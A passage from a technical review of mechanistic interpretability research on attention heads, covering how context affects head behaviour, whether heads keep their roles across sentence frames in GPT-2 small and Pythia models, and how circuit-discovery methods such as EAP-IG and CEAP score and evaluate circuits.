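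The count of 33 is weak evidence by itself. If the query and key matrices were random, about half of the eigenvalues would be negative too, since reversing the sign of one matrix reverses the sign of every eigenvalue. The important question is how the vectors of real tokens line up with the negative directions. The steering test bears on this because it used real tokens, but it recalculated the table of scores and didn't measure the model's predictions. It therefore supports an explanation of where the head attends but doesn't show what the head contributes to the output.

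### What shuffled word lists leave out

The table of scores for head 1.5 contains only the term tᵢᵀWtⱼ. The ablations are the only evidence that the other three terms are small, and they may understate the effect of context because each shuffled list contained much the same mixture of colours, animals and numbers. The first attention layer produces something like a running average of recent tokens, which would hardly differ between these lists, so replacing the layer's output with its mean discards very little information. The same replacement would discard much more on ordinary text, where one passage is about cooking and another about war.

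Word lists also contain few of the function words, punctuation marks and word pieces that compete for the head's attention in ordinary text. It isn't obvious which category "of" or a comma belongs to. Word pieces are particularly difficult for GPT-2 models, which take several layers to combine them. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) found that the larger models GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL needed about seven layers to recover most of a word's meaning from two pieces. If GPT-2 small is similar, head 1.5 reads the pieces of an animal's name long before the model has combined them. The head could then link "cat" to "dog" but miss a rarer animal whose name is split into pieces, even if later layers identify the animal correctly.

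Kissane and colleagues, who surveyed heads on natural text with sparse autoencoders, labelled this head differently, as related to succession or pairs. "Monday" and "Tuesday" fit both descriptions, but "cat" and "horse" fit only the one from the word lists. The two may be compatible, because the survey's description is based on what the head writes and the other on where it attends. For instance, a head that attends from "Tuesday" to "Monday" could help the model predict "Wednesday". The head may also link words of all categories but affect the output mainly when the words form a sequence.

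No later study seems to have tested the category rule on running text, though it wouldn't be difficult. One could take a large sample of web pages, look up each token pair's expected score in the table, and compare it with the score in the model. Apart from the effects of rescaling, any difference between the two scores would be due to context. One could then replace the head's attention with the attention calculated from the table and measure how much the model's predictions changed.

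McDougall and colleagues tested their account of head 10.7, the copy suppressor, by a similar standard, and it explained 76.9 per cent of the head's effect. The word lists provide no comparable figure for head 1.5, although such an early head may be easier to predict because less context has reached the residual stream by that layer.

### Splitting the score into features

In later layers, a single context part is too crude to explain much. Kamath and colleagues take the expansion further with a method they call QK (query-key) attribution. They write the stream at each token as a sum of sparse-autoencoder features, a constant and a remainder. Multiplying these out splits the score into a sum of terms, with one for every pair of a query feature and a key feature, plus terms for the constants and remainders. The method uses a linear approximation where the model rescales the stream. The largest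 terms show which features at the query and the key made the head attend.

One study of Claude Haiku 3.5 used a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary". The model continues with "Sue". Features for "Mary" at the query matched features for "the token after Mary" at the key. Features for the name of an aunt or uncle at the query also matched the same kind of features at the key. The cross terms, such as "Mary" at the query with "name of an aunt or uncle" at the key, were weak. The heads therefore responded to at least two kinds of similarity and added the results. They also attended more to names in general, because of the constant at the query.

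A single similarity score for the two tokens can't represent this effect of the surrounding words. "Mary" and "Sue" are both first names, so their vectors presumably have something in common in any text. But the match with "the token after Mary" comes from the context part of the key and exists only because of an earlier sentence. A table like the one for head 1.5 would not show it.

To test such explanations, Kamath and colleagues changed features only where certain heads used them to decide where to attend. In a similar text about "Aunt Sally", removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from the key made the model predict common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". They had to intervene on between 3 and 10 per cent of the model's heads, probably because later heads began to attend to "Sally" when the earlier ones stopped. They needed fewer than half as many when they held the attention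 of the other heads fixed. Context can therefore also change a head's attention to a token through what other heads have already done with that token.

Context at the query can also strengthen a response that is always present. The heads that select the correct option in multiple-choice questions get part of their score from the constant at the query, so they tend to attend to correct answers in any text. Another part comes from query features indicating that the model has to choose an option. When Kamath and colleagues moved the "correct answer" features to a different option, the model's answer changed.

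Yes-or-no questions provide the clearest case of a match that depends on context. When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two fit together, and others attend if they don't. Kamath and colleagues call these concordance and discordance heads. "Banana" and "yellow" raised the score in concordance heads and lowered it in discordance heads, while "banana" and "red" did the opposite. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' query input changed the answer from yes to no. The eigenvalues of W were mostly positive in the concordance heads and mostly negative in the discordance heads, so here too their signs reflect whether a head attends to matches or mismatches.

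The same heads also helped to check "18+5=23". At "23", the query carried a feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5, which matched the "5" in the sum. The tokens "23" and "5" do not match in every context. Both also appear in "17+5=23", but there a head that checks the sum should respond in the opposite way.

QK attribution explains scores but not the competition between them, a limit that Kamath and colleagues acknowledge. They can calculate the terms for every token in the text, including those that lower a score, but they have to look by hand for the ones that explain why a head ignored a token. In the softmax example's long text, the method would correctly show that the similar word's score hadn't changed, but it wouldn't by itself show why the weight had fallen from 0.64 to 0.18.

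### Repetition raises a word's own probability

Researchers sometimes infer a head's response from the model's predictions, but a context effect unrelated to similarity can distort this evidence. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that models give a word a higher probability just because it appeared earlier in the text. They call this contextual entrainment. Unlike copying by induction heads, it doesn't require the preceding words to repeat as well.

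They asked GPT-2 XL and four Llama models questions such as what colour mangoes are on the inside, and put one of several contexts in front:

- a related fact, such as that bananas are white on the inside
- an unrelated fact, such as that Ottawa is the capital of Canada
- a single random word, such as "Promotion"
- a false statement, such as that bananas are green on the inside

In each case, the context made its key word a more likely answer. These words typically started with probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, and the context could multiply those probabilities by 10 to 100. The probability rose even for the random words, where similarity to the question cannot be the cause.

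Meaning still affected the size of the increase, as false statements raised the probability of their key word more than true ones did. Related contexts sometimes helped the model as well. Llama-3.1-8B tended to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football", but a preceding sentence about Russian made "Spanish" more likely.

These measurements of predictions don't show that any head's score for a pair of tokens has changed, but they do show what a control has to include. Suppose a researcher adds "goat" to a text and finds that the model becomes more likely to predict "goat" after "lamb". The increase might come from the similarity of the two animals, but "promotion" would also have become more likely if she had added that instead. She needs to run both versions and compare the increases.

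Niu and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained an on/off switch for each of the model's 1,024 heads, rewarding suppression of the distracting word and penalizing the number of heads turned off. For questions about capital cities, the procedure selected 36 heads. A context that named another capital normally raised that city's logit from 8.75 to 12.99. With the 36 heads off, the logit rose only from 7.87 to 8.01. For other kinds of question, the procedure selected different sets of 30 to 110 heads, so Niu and colleagues concluded that the heads are specific to the type of fact.

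Liu and Chu (2026) qualify this conclusion in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, a study of whole sentences in 26 models. They trained switches to select heads separately for 16 types of fact, then collected the heads selected for at least half of the types. This shared set contained 2 to 4 per cent of the heads in each of the six models they tested this way. Normally, including a sentence in the prompt raised the average log-probability of its tokens by 2.02, which makes each token about 7.5 times as likely. Turning off the shared heads reduced the increase to 1.11, while turning off random sets of the same size left it at 2.01. Turning off the heads selected for each type of fact reduced it almost to zero. So some heads promote repeated text whatever the type of fact, but the rest of the effect depends on heads that differ between types.

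Liu and Chu also found that the relative effects of repetition and topic depend on model size. In the Qwen3 family, on questions about people's opinions, the increase for a repeated sentence fell from 3.91 in the smallest model to 3.35 in the largest, while the increase for a suitable answer that hadn't appeared in the prompt rose from 0.06 to 0.27. They suggest that larger models rely less on the exact words of the context and more on its topic and style. For false statements, however, the repetition effect grew slightly with size. If the general pattern holds, controlling for repeated words would matter most in small models such as GPT-2, and researchers studying larger models would also have to match the topic.

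### When two outputs are similar

Some researchers measure how similar a head's outputs are at two tokens. This similarity need not match the attention between the tokens, because a head's output at a token is a weighted average of the values it has read. If "lamb" and "engine" both attend mainly to the same full stop, the head writes nearly the same vector at both, although neither attends to the other and the words have very different meanings.

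Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025), in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, ran 20,000 texts of 128 tokens each through a 12-layer BERT model and measured the similarity of each head's outputs for every pair of tokens by taking their dot product. In BERT, unlike GPT-2, each token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. In the early layers, pairs with high dot products could be almost any distance apart. In the middle layers they were very close together, and in the last layers slightly further apart. Some heads in the last layer produced similar outputs mainly for repeated words, and one of them did so across the whole text.

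The shared full stop may explain part of this. Halevi and colleagues found that most attention in the last layers went to full stops and commas. Tokens in the same sentence may often read from the same punctuation mark, which would make their outputs alike whatever the tokens were. More than 33 per cent of the high-similarity pairs lay within one sentence, which Halevi and colleagues considered more than chance would produce, because a text had only three or four sentences. But the share expected by chance depends on the lengths of the sentences. If three sentences have 60, 40 and 28 tokens, about 36 per cent of randomly chosen pairs fall within one sentence.

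The dot product also depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions. Two identical vectors of length 2 have a dot product of 4, while vectors of lengths 10 and 2 with a cosine similarity of 0.3 have a dot product of 6. One token with an unusually long output vector can therefore appear in many of the highest-scoring pairs. Halevi and colleagues observed that in each text, a head's strongest pairs mostly involved a single common token. They took this as a sign of specialisation, but a long output vector at that token would produce the same pattern.

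Cosine similarity removes the effect of vector length but still needs a baseline. Busigin and Pinter split words into two pieces for Llama 2 7B and compared what the second layer's attention wrote at the second piece of each word. The average cosine similarity was 0.95 for pairs of words that shared the first piece, such as "fo" in "folder" and "food", compared with a baseline of 0.74 for words with different first pieces. The baseline was much lower for the three individual heads that mattered most.

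| Output compared | Same first piece | Different first piece |
|---|---|---|
| Whole attention layer | 0.948 | 0.739 |
| Head 1.24 | 0.923 | 0.214 |
| Head 1.27 | 0.998 | 0.144 |
| Head 1.28 | 0.834 | 0.231 |

Readers need the right-hand column to interpret a similarity of 0.74, which would be ordinary for the whole layer but remarkable for head 1.27.

Busigin and Pinter made this comparison because they couldn't assume that the outputs would match. If two words share their first piece, the heads can read the same value from it, but a different second piece can change the query and so the attention. Here the change made little difference. When the words in a pair shared their first piece, copying the layer's attention output from one to the other closed only 1 per cent of the gap between well and badly reconstructed words. When the first piece differed instead, copying the output closed 53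 per cent.

These inputs contained only an opening marker and the two pieces, so there was hardly any competition for attention, but the kind of sequence still mattered. Busigin and Pinter repeated the experiment with ordinary pairs of words, such as "the cat" and "a cat", using a measure that suited both cases. Copying the attention output closed 51 per cent of the gap for split words but only 6 per cent for ordinary pairs, so the same attention layer had about eight times the effect when the preceding token was part of the same word.

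Busigin and Pinter also tested whether a measurement made without context applies to running text. They looked for a direction in the residual stream that separates split words the model reconstructs well from those it reconstructs badly. After the third layer of Llama 2 7B, a direction fitted on isolated words ranked a well-reconstructed word above a badly reconstructed one 94 per cent of the time, and 91 per cent of the time on new words in Wikipedia sentences. Across twelve models, the rate fell by at most 4 percentage points at the corresponding early layer. In deeper layers, the direction from isolated words did much worse on Wikipedia sentences than one fitted on them. Busigin and Pinter attribute this to the context that accumulates at each token as it passes through the model. If attention heads follow the same pattern, a similarity curve from a word list is more likely to hold in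 prose for an early head such as 1.5 than for one near the end of the model.

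## Whether the same heads keep their role in a new sentence frame

Context can change how strongly a head responds to a word without changing the head's role in the model. To find out whether the role changes, a researcher can choose the heads first and then change the sentence frame. A prediction about heads chosen in advance can fail, whereas searching the whole model again for each new sentence nearly always turns up some set of heads.

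Two studies test such predictions in detail, but they measure different things. One examines heads that link an ambiguous noun to its modifier and has mixed results. The other examines the circuit for sentences about Mary and John and concludes that the heads keep their roles.

### Picking heads that read the modifier

Rivière and Trott took their sentences from RAW-C, the dataset that includes "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Each of its 112 words appears in four sentences, two for each meaning. The four sentences form six pairs, so the dataset has 672 pairs. For each pair, people rated how related the two uses of the word are, from 1 (totally unrelated) to 5 (the same sense). Rivière and Trott used only the nouns, which left 504 pairs, because the verbs in RAW-C get their meaning from words that come after them, as in "broke the promise", and a Pythia model can't attend to later words.

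Rivière and Trott first measured how well a model distinguishes the meanings. For each pair, they calculated the cosine distance between the model's two vectors for the noun. The model's disambiguation score is R², the share of the variation in people's ratings that these distances explain. Pythia-14M, with 24 heads, scored 0.15. Pythia-410M, with 384 heads, scored 0.52, not far below the 0.64 that the researchers give as human performance.

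Next, Rivière and Trott tracked each head's attention weight from the noun to its modifier through training, at 154 points for Pythia-14M and 20 for Pythia-410M. They looked for heads whose attention rose together with the disambiguation score. In Pythia-14M, heads (3,1) and (3,2), both in layer 3, stood out. By the end of training, (3,2) gave the modifier an average weight of 0.76. Pythia-410M had many more candidates, mostly in the first four layers, with a few in the last three. When a modifier consisted of several tokens, Rivière and Trott averaged the weights, which understates the total attention to the word. For example, a head that gives 0.7 to one piece of "marinated" and 0.1 to the other gets a score of 0.4, although it gives the whole word 0.8.

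If a head's attention to the modifier rises along with the disambiguation score, that is weak evidence that the head has anything to do with meaning. The disambiguation score jumped near training steps 1,000 and 2,000, and heads that attend to the preceding token appear in Pythia models at about the same time. Since the modifier in these sentences always stands directly before the noun, any head that attends to the preceding token would seem to track disambiguation. The models were also learning basic grammar at this point. In nine versions of Pythia-14M with different starting weights, the preference for "wooden beam" over "beam wooden" rose in similar jumps, and it predicted the disambiguation score better than the training step did. The heads could just be helping the model learn how English noun phrases work.

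### Three stress tests

Rivière and Trott therefore put the heads through three tests. In the first, they compared a head's attention to the modifier with its attention to preceding tokens in general:

excess = A_h(noun, modifier) − R_h

R_h is the average weight the head gives to the immediately preceding token, the same measure Trott used on stories. If that average is 0.7 and the weight from "lamb" to "friendly" is 0.6, the excess is −0.1, so the head gives the modifier no more weight than it gives preceding tokens on average.

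The comparison is strict because tokens near the start of a sentence can attend to few others, which inflates the average. Even a head that spreads its attention evenly would therefore have a negative excess. But the comparison is also lenient, because a head that attends more to any content word than to words like "the" would pass.

The second test separated the modifier from the noun with a phrase that adds little meaning, as in "friendly sort of lamb" (310 sentences). The third changed the part of speech of the cue (360 sentences). In some of these sentences, an earlier verb determined the meaning of an ambiguous noun, as in "He polished the case" and "He filed the case". In others, an earlier noun determined the meaning of an ambiguous verb, as in "The glass was broken" and "The promise was broken".

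The results for three of the heads show the range:

| Head | More attention to the modifier than to preceding tokens in general? | Still on the modifier after "sort of"? | Attends to cues that are verbs or nouns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,1) in Pythia-14M | During training, but not at the end | Yes | No, except perhaps briefly to nouns |
| (3,2) in Pythia-14M | Yes | No, it moves to "of" | No |
| (1,14) in Pythia-410M | Yes | Yes | Yes |

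Head (3,2) had looked like the best candidate, but it mainly attends to whatever comes just before the noun. Inserting the phrase also made several heads in layers 1, 2 and 4 attend strongly to "of", though they had ignored the modifier when it was next to the noun. Rivière and Trott suspect that these heads respond to very common words. The phrase also changes the grammar so that "friendly" modifies "sort", which means a head that links adjectives to the nouns they modify could fail this test even if distance doesn't affect it. "The friendly young lamb" would add distance while keeping "friendly" as a modifier of "lamb".

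When the cue was a verb or a noun, other heads in Pythia-14M attended to it, mostly in layer 6. Almost none of the heads that attended to verbs also attended to nouns. Distance can't explain why (3,1) failed here, because "polished" is only two words before "case", while "friendly" is three words before "lamb" in the sentence that (3,1) handled well. But the sentences with "broken" change more than the cue's part of speech. The ambiguous word in them is itself a verb, so the query changes along with the key.

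Pythia-410M did better. Heads (1,14) and (1,7) kept their attention on the cue in both the second and third tests, and (4,7) and (6,10) attended to cues of either part of speech. Some other heads clearly attended more to one part of speech, such as (6,5) to nouns and (4,4) to verbs. Rivière and Trott suggest that a larger model has room for heads with more abstract functions. That may be right, but the larger model also had sixteen times as many heads, so it was more likely that at least one would pass. A head that attends broadly to content words earlier in the sentence would do well on all three tests. Rivière and Trott leave open whether the heads respond to ambiguous words in particular, and suggest testing this by comparing "marinated lamb" with "marinated pork".

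They ranked the heads in the larger model by the average of five standardised scores: how closely a head's attention tracked disambiguation during training, its excess over preceding tokens, and its attention to the cue after "sort of", to verb cues and to noun cues. The top six were (1,14), (4,7), (1,3), (2,3), (6,10) and (1,13). These six did not necessarily pass every test, since a very high score on one measure can make up for a low one on another.

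### What happened when the heads were disabled

Attention to the modifier doesn't show that the model uses the modifier, so Rivière and Trott also disabled the heads. In one version, they set a head's query and key matrices to zero. The head still writes to the residual stream, but its attention no longer depends on which words it compares. In another, they reset the two matrices to their values after the first training step. As a control, they did the same to other heads in the same layers. The table gives the damage beyond what disabling the control heads caused, estimated over all the training points.

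| Model | Query and key matrices | Extra fall in R² | Extra fall as a share of the intact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M, layer 3 | Zero | 0.03 | 21 percentage points |
| Pythia-14M, layer 3 | Values from step 1 | 0.05 | 33 percentage points |
| Pythia-410M, average of layers | Zero | 0.001 | 0.7 percentage points |
| Pythia-410M, average of layers | Values from step 1 | 0.001 | 0.4 percentage points |

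The effect in the larger model is tiny, and there is none in its last layer, which gave the best disambiguation score. Rivière and Trott think that several heads do overlapping work, so the model still works without any one of them. This is plausible, since GPT-2 small also has heads that take over when others are missing. Still, the heads with the most robust attention have hardly any demonstrated effect.

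In the small model, the attention patterns conflict with the results of disabling heads. At step 2,000, disabling (3,1) and (3,2) together did much more damage in layer 3 than disabling either alone. By the end of training, disabling (3,2) alone did nearly as much damage as disabling both. So (3,1) barely mattered to the finished model, even though its attention stayed on the modifier after "sort of" while the attention of (3,2) moved to "of".

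All these measurements come from the original sentences because only those have human ratings, a limit that Rivière and Trott acknowledge. In "She liked the friendly sort of lamb", (3,2) attends mostly to "of", so (3,1) could be much more important than in the original frame, or a head that nobody has examined could take over the role. The experiment doesn't distinguish these cases.

New ratings would help, but the researchers could run a simpler test without them. They already know which of the altered sentences share a meaning, since "friendly sort of lamb" refers to the animal just as "friendly lamb" does. They could measure how much further apart the noun's vectors are in pairs with different meanings than in pairs with the same meaning, and see whether disabling (3,1) reduces that difference.

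### The name circuit on sentences that should defeat it

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested a whole circuit this way. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small completes sentences about Mary and John by detecting which name occurs twice and outputting the other. This procedure should fail if both names occur twice, so Nainani and colleagues added "Mary was happy" after the opening clause and made "John gave a drink to" a separate sentence.

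A longer version also has "Mary sat on a bench" after "Mary was happy", so "Mary" occurs three times and "John" twice. A model that suppressed the most repeated name would predict "John" here. Nainani and colleagues generated 200 prompts of each kind and measured the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John", first in the full model and then in the original 26-head circuit. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit's logit difference equals the full model's.

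| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model still prefers "Mary" in the new sentences, but less strongly. A difference of 2.12 makes "Mary" about eight times as probable as "John", compared with more than thirty times in the original sentences. The circuit does almost as well as before, and on the longest prompts its preference for the correct name is more than twice as strong as the model's. Most of its heads attend to much the same tokens as before, with weights that differ by less than 0.05. Someone who looked only at the circuit would therefore miss the change in the model and conclude that the circuit generalises perfectly.

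### Why the circuit outperformed the model

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the way researchers test circuits. They call the effect S2 hacking, because S2 is their label for the second "John" (the second occurrence of the subject). It works as follows:

1. To run the circuit alone, the researcher replaces every connection outside it with an average value.
2. Wang and colleagues found the circuit on sentences in which only "John" repeats. It therefore keeps the connections by which the second "John" reaches the heads that detect repetition, but not the corresponding connections from other words.
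3. In the new sentences, the full model also registers that "Mary" repeats. The test removes this signal, because it travels along connections outside the circuit.
4. The circuit is left with a signal about "John" only. Its S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from "John", and the circuit outputs "Mary".

The test has in effect removed the information that made the new sentences difficult. For example, in the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary". Duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 show the same change. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend much more to "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model still gets the answer right so often.

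Nainani and colleagues then restored the missing connections from the repeated "Mary" to the duplicate-token and previous-token heads. This added 10 connections for the second "Mary" and another 10 for the third to the 110 in the original circuit. The circuit then did worse at the task but matched the full model more closely. Its logit difference fell to 1.62 for the shorter prompts and 0.97 for the longer ones, giving a faithfulness of 0.77 and 0.79.

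They conclude that GPT-2 small reuses all 26 heads. Since they built the new circuits by adding connections to the old one, the complete overlap is partly a result of the method. Their path patching on the new sentences is better evidence of reuse. The same name movers and S-inhibition heads had the largest effects, and no new head had a comparable one. The signal from the second "Mary" also passed through the same heads as the signal from "John", but had the opposite effect on the answer. The "Mary" signal made the S-inhibition heads steer attention away from "Mary".

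Unexpectedly, both the full model and the extended circuit did better when "Mary" came first in the opening clause. Nainani and colleagues suggest that previous-token head 2.2, which responds mainly to whichever name comes first, helps determine which repeated name the model suppresses. But this doesn't fit easily with the original account, in which later heads should detect the repetition of "Mary" more easily, and suppress the name more, if head 2.2 marks it more strongly. The study leaves this mechanism for future work.

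An isolated circuit can fail to reproduce a model's mistakes on the original sentences too. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 small's choices with those of the 26-head circuit. The two matched 99.5 per cent of the time when the model chose the right name, but only 15 per cent of the time when it chose the wrong one. The model rarely makes mistakes on these templates, so these mismatches barely affect the circuit's average score.

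Zhang and colleagues searched for omitted heads that would make the circuit reproduce the model's mistakes. They restored 63 combinations of head and sentence position, then tested the result on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong. The share of these mistakes that the circuit reproduced rose from 14 to 75 per cent, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. In one example, the restored heads changed the queries of the S-inhibition heads and name movers, and the circuit, like the model, then chose "Courtney" instead of "Sara". The known heads were still active, but the restored heads changed what they did. Such influences matter more in a new frame where the model makes more mistakes, and a test of the isolated circuit would miss them.

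### Three meanings of "the same role"

These studies use at least three standards to judge whether a head does the same thing in a new sentence, and a head can meet one but not another. The first is that it attends to the corresponding word, the second is that it affects the output in the corresponding way, and the third is that it carries out the same step of the same algorithm.

Pythia-14M's head (3,1) attends to the modifier in two frames, but its effect in the finished model is small in one frame and unknown in the other. In the Mary sentences, the heads that detect repetition keep their function and their connections to later heads, but they now also lower the probability of the right answer. It makes sense to say that they keep their role, because they still do what they did before, and whether this helps depends on which name repeats. A role should therefore not include a contribution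 to the right answer. It could be described as "signals that this name has occurred before", which could hold in many sentences, rather than "helps the model say 'Mary'", which is a result in one kind of sentence.

The algorithm Wang and colleagues described does not explain why GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" when both names repeat. If the model only discarded repeated names, it would not favor either one. It must also use something else that distinguishes the names, perhaps that "John" is the subject of the last clause or that it is the more recent name. The same heads may be involved in both frames, and the published description may still be too narrow for either.

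A head can keep its role even when its inputs change. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) compares sentences that differ in the order in which the two names first appear. It reports that name mover 9.9 copies the name in both orders, but the signals it receives in the two orders have a negative cosine similarity, which means they point in roughly opposing directions. The signals used by induction head 5.9 match almost exactly across the two orders.

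Trott proposes several ways in which parts of two models can correspond, and two of them are also useful for comparing sentence frames. Functional correspondence means the parts do the same job, and relational correspondence means they interact with other parts in the same way. Trott regards only functional correspondence as strictly necessary. By that standard, head 9.9 keeps its role when the names change places, but a researcher who wanted to steer the model by editing the head's input would need a different edit for each order.

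Conversely, the same computation can occur in different places. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* describes three small transformers that learned the same simple prediction task from different starting weights. Each did the task in a three-dimensional part of its internal space. These parts were almost perpendicular to one another, but once their coordinates were aligned, their contents had an average correlation of about 0.99. Something similar could happen between frames within one model. The layer-6 heads in Pythia-14M may do for "polished" what (3,2) does for "marinated". If so, (3,2) has a narrow role in a method that the model uses more widely to settle meanings.

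### Moving a head's output to another sentence

The most direct way to test what a head carries is to copy its output into a different sentence. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, applied this test to three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral). The prompts posed simple problems in arithmetic, comparison, digits, dates and clock times. For each kind of problem, Quirke looked for heads that passed three easier tests:

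- Removing the head damages answers to this kind of problem more than answers to others.
- A simple classifier can read from the head's output which kind of problem the prompt poses.
- After the head has been removed, restoring its own output in the same prompt repairs most of the damage.

One first-layer head in Qwen passed all three on clock-time problems, and restoring its output within the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage. Quirke then copied the head's output from a prompt about adding times into one about subtracting them, which made the answer that addition would give about 3.4 times as probable. Copying the output from another subtraction prompt raised the probability of that answer even more, by a factor of about 3.8. So the head was apparently carrying something general about the prompt that had little to do with addition.

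Quirke lists eight heads or sets of heads whose output repaired the damage when restored within the prompt. None of them passed the transfer test. Some outputs had almost no effect in the new prompt, some pushed the answer the wrong way, and some did no better than the control. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type, with 25 items for each type.

A failed transfer is also hard to interpret. Quirke tried the method on an internal signal known to carry a task. Adding the signal to a prompt that didn't specify the task raised the success rate from 27 to 80 per cent, but adding it to a prompt that asked for the opposite task had no effect. A head could therefore carry the instruction to add and still fail to override a prompt to subtract. So a successful transfer is strong evidence that a head has a general role, but a failed transfer is only weak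 evidence that it doesn't.

When researchers compare templates, they often seem to find that results carry over only partly. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026), a study of contextual entrainment, compares how much its interventions recover within one template and across two. Recovery was 11 to 14 per cent lower across templates for three kinds of relation between words, but 44 per cent lower for taxonomic relations (0.97 rather than 1.72), a difference that an average over all four would hide.

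### What would show that a role is general

Before claiming that a head has a general role, a researcher has to describe the role without mentioning the frame. For the lamb sentences, the description could be "signals, at an ambiguous noun, which meaning an earlier word supports". She would choose the head using one set of sentences, write down what it should do in others, and then test it on frames she didn't use to choose it. These should include reworded sentences, inserted adjectives, verb cues and sentences from a corpus.

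The decisive test would be to transfer a head's output from one frame to another. The researcher saves the head's output at "lamb" in "She liked the marinated lamb" and inserts it at "lamb" in "The cook asked about the friendly lamb". If the output carries the food sense of "lamb", the model's prediction for the next adjective should shift from "tame" towards "tender". As with ordinary patching, she can express the change in the logit difference between these adjectives as a share of the change produced by replacing "friendly" with "marinated" in the second sentence.

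The result needs two controls. The first control patches in the head's output from "She liked the friendly lamb", which has the same sentence frame as the source of the main patch but supports the meaning already present, so it should change the answer very little. If it changes the answer about as much as the main patch does, the patch is carrying information about the frame, as in Quirke's clock-time example. The second patches in an output from another head in the same layer to show how much any patch of this kind disturbs the model.

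The transfer should go in the predicted direction in nearly all the frames and clearly exceed the controls. Its size can vary, because several heads may share a role and their contributions can change from one sentence to the next without any head changing its role. The researcher should also remove the head in each frame while holding later heads at their normal outputs, because backup heads could otherwise compensate for its removal and make an important head look useless.

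Head (1,14) in Pythia-410M would be a natural choice for this experiment. Its attention pattern has held up in three kinds of sentence, but nobody has shown what it contributes in two of them. There is better causal evidence for the name movers in GPT-2 small, but it comes from a narrower range of frames. Nainani and colleagues added sentences in the middle and kept the ending the same, so the name movers always acted at the word "to" after a verb of giving. The sentence "Mary and John went to the store, and the person John bought a drink for was" should also be completed with "Mary", but the model has to predict the name at "was" instead of "to". If heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 still copy "Mary" there, their role does not depend on the ending in which Wang and colleagues found them.

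## Whether each template has its own circuit

Testing known heads in a new sentence can show that they still work there, but not what else the model uses. Researchers can instead search the whole model for each template and compare the circuits they find. Several studies did this in 2026, and two wordings of the same task often produced circuits with few connections in common. The model may solve the task differently for each wording, or the search may be unstable, since searches with the same wording produce circuits that differ just as much.

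### How a search scores connections

An edge connects the output of one component to the input of a later one. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges, and patching them one at a time is slow, so researchers usually estimate the effects from gradients. The gradient for an edge is how fast the model's output score changes when the value on that edge changes slightly. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies this gradient by the difference in the edge's value between the original and altered prompts to estimate the effect of patching the edge. It takes two forward runs and one backward run to do this for all edges.

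The gradient can change on the way from one prompt to the other, so EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients) measures it at many points in between. It blends the token vectors of the two prompts in n steps, from altered to original, and averages the gradients. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a variant called conductance-based EAP, or CEAP. It multiplies each gradient by the distance that the edge's value moves in that step. If a₀ to aₙ are the values on the edge and g₀ to gₙ₋₁ are the gradients, the scores are

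EAP-IG = (aₙ − a₀) · (g₀ + g₁ + … + gₙ₋₁) / n

CEAP = g₀(a₁ − a₀) + g₁(a₂ − a₁) + … + gₙ₋₁(aₙ − aₙ₋₁)

The next table adapts an example from their proof, with three steps.

| Edge | Movement in each step | Gradient in each step | EAP-IG | CEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 5 × 2/3 ≈ 3.3 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |
| B | 3, 3, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 9 × 1/3 = 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

Edge A changes the output by 2 and edge B by 3. EAP-IG ranks A above B because it counts A's large movement in the middle step, which had no effect. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches. Real models also combine branches in other ways, so the guarantee holds only approximately for them.

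Both methods average each edge's score over many prompts, keep the edges with the largest averages, positive or negative, and then delete any that don't lead to the model's output. The researcher chooses how many edges to keep.

### How to measure fit and overlap

Researchers usually calculate the faithfulness of such a circuit from how far it and the full model move when the input changes from the altered prompt to the original:

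faithfulness = (C₁ − M₀) / (M₁ − M₀)

M₁ and M₀ are the full model's scores on the original and the altered prompt. C₁ is the circuit's score on the original prompt when every edge outside the circuit takes its value from the altered prompt. If the full model scores −0.3 on the altered prompt and 0.3 on the original, and the circuit scores 0.24, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.54 / 0.6 = 0.9.

The faithfulness ratio can be misleading when the full model's output barely changes. If the model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.07, the faithfulness is 7, although the two changes differ by only 0.06. For one prompt, Wu and colleagues found a circuit of 31 edges that missed the ideal value of 1 by only 0.27, while a larger circuit missed it by about 80. Such extreme values mostly came from prompts that barely affected the full model. They recommend summing the changes over all prompts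 before dividing, which gives these prompts less influence.

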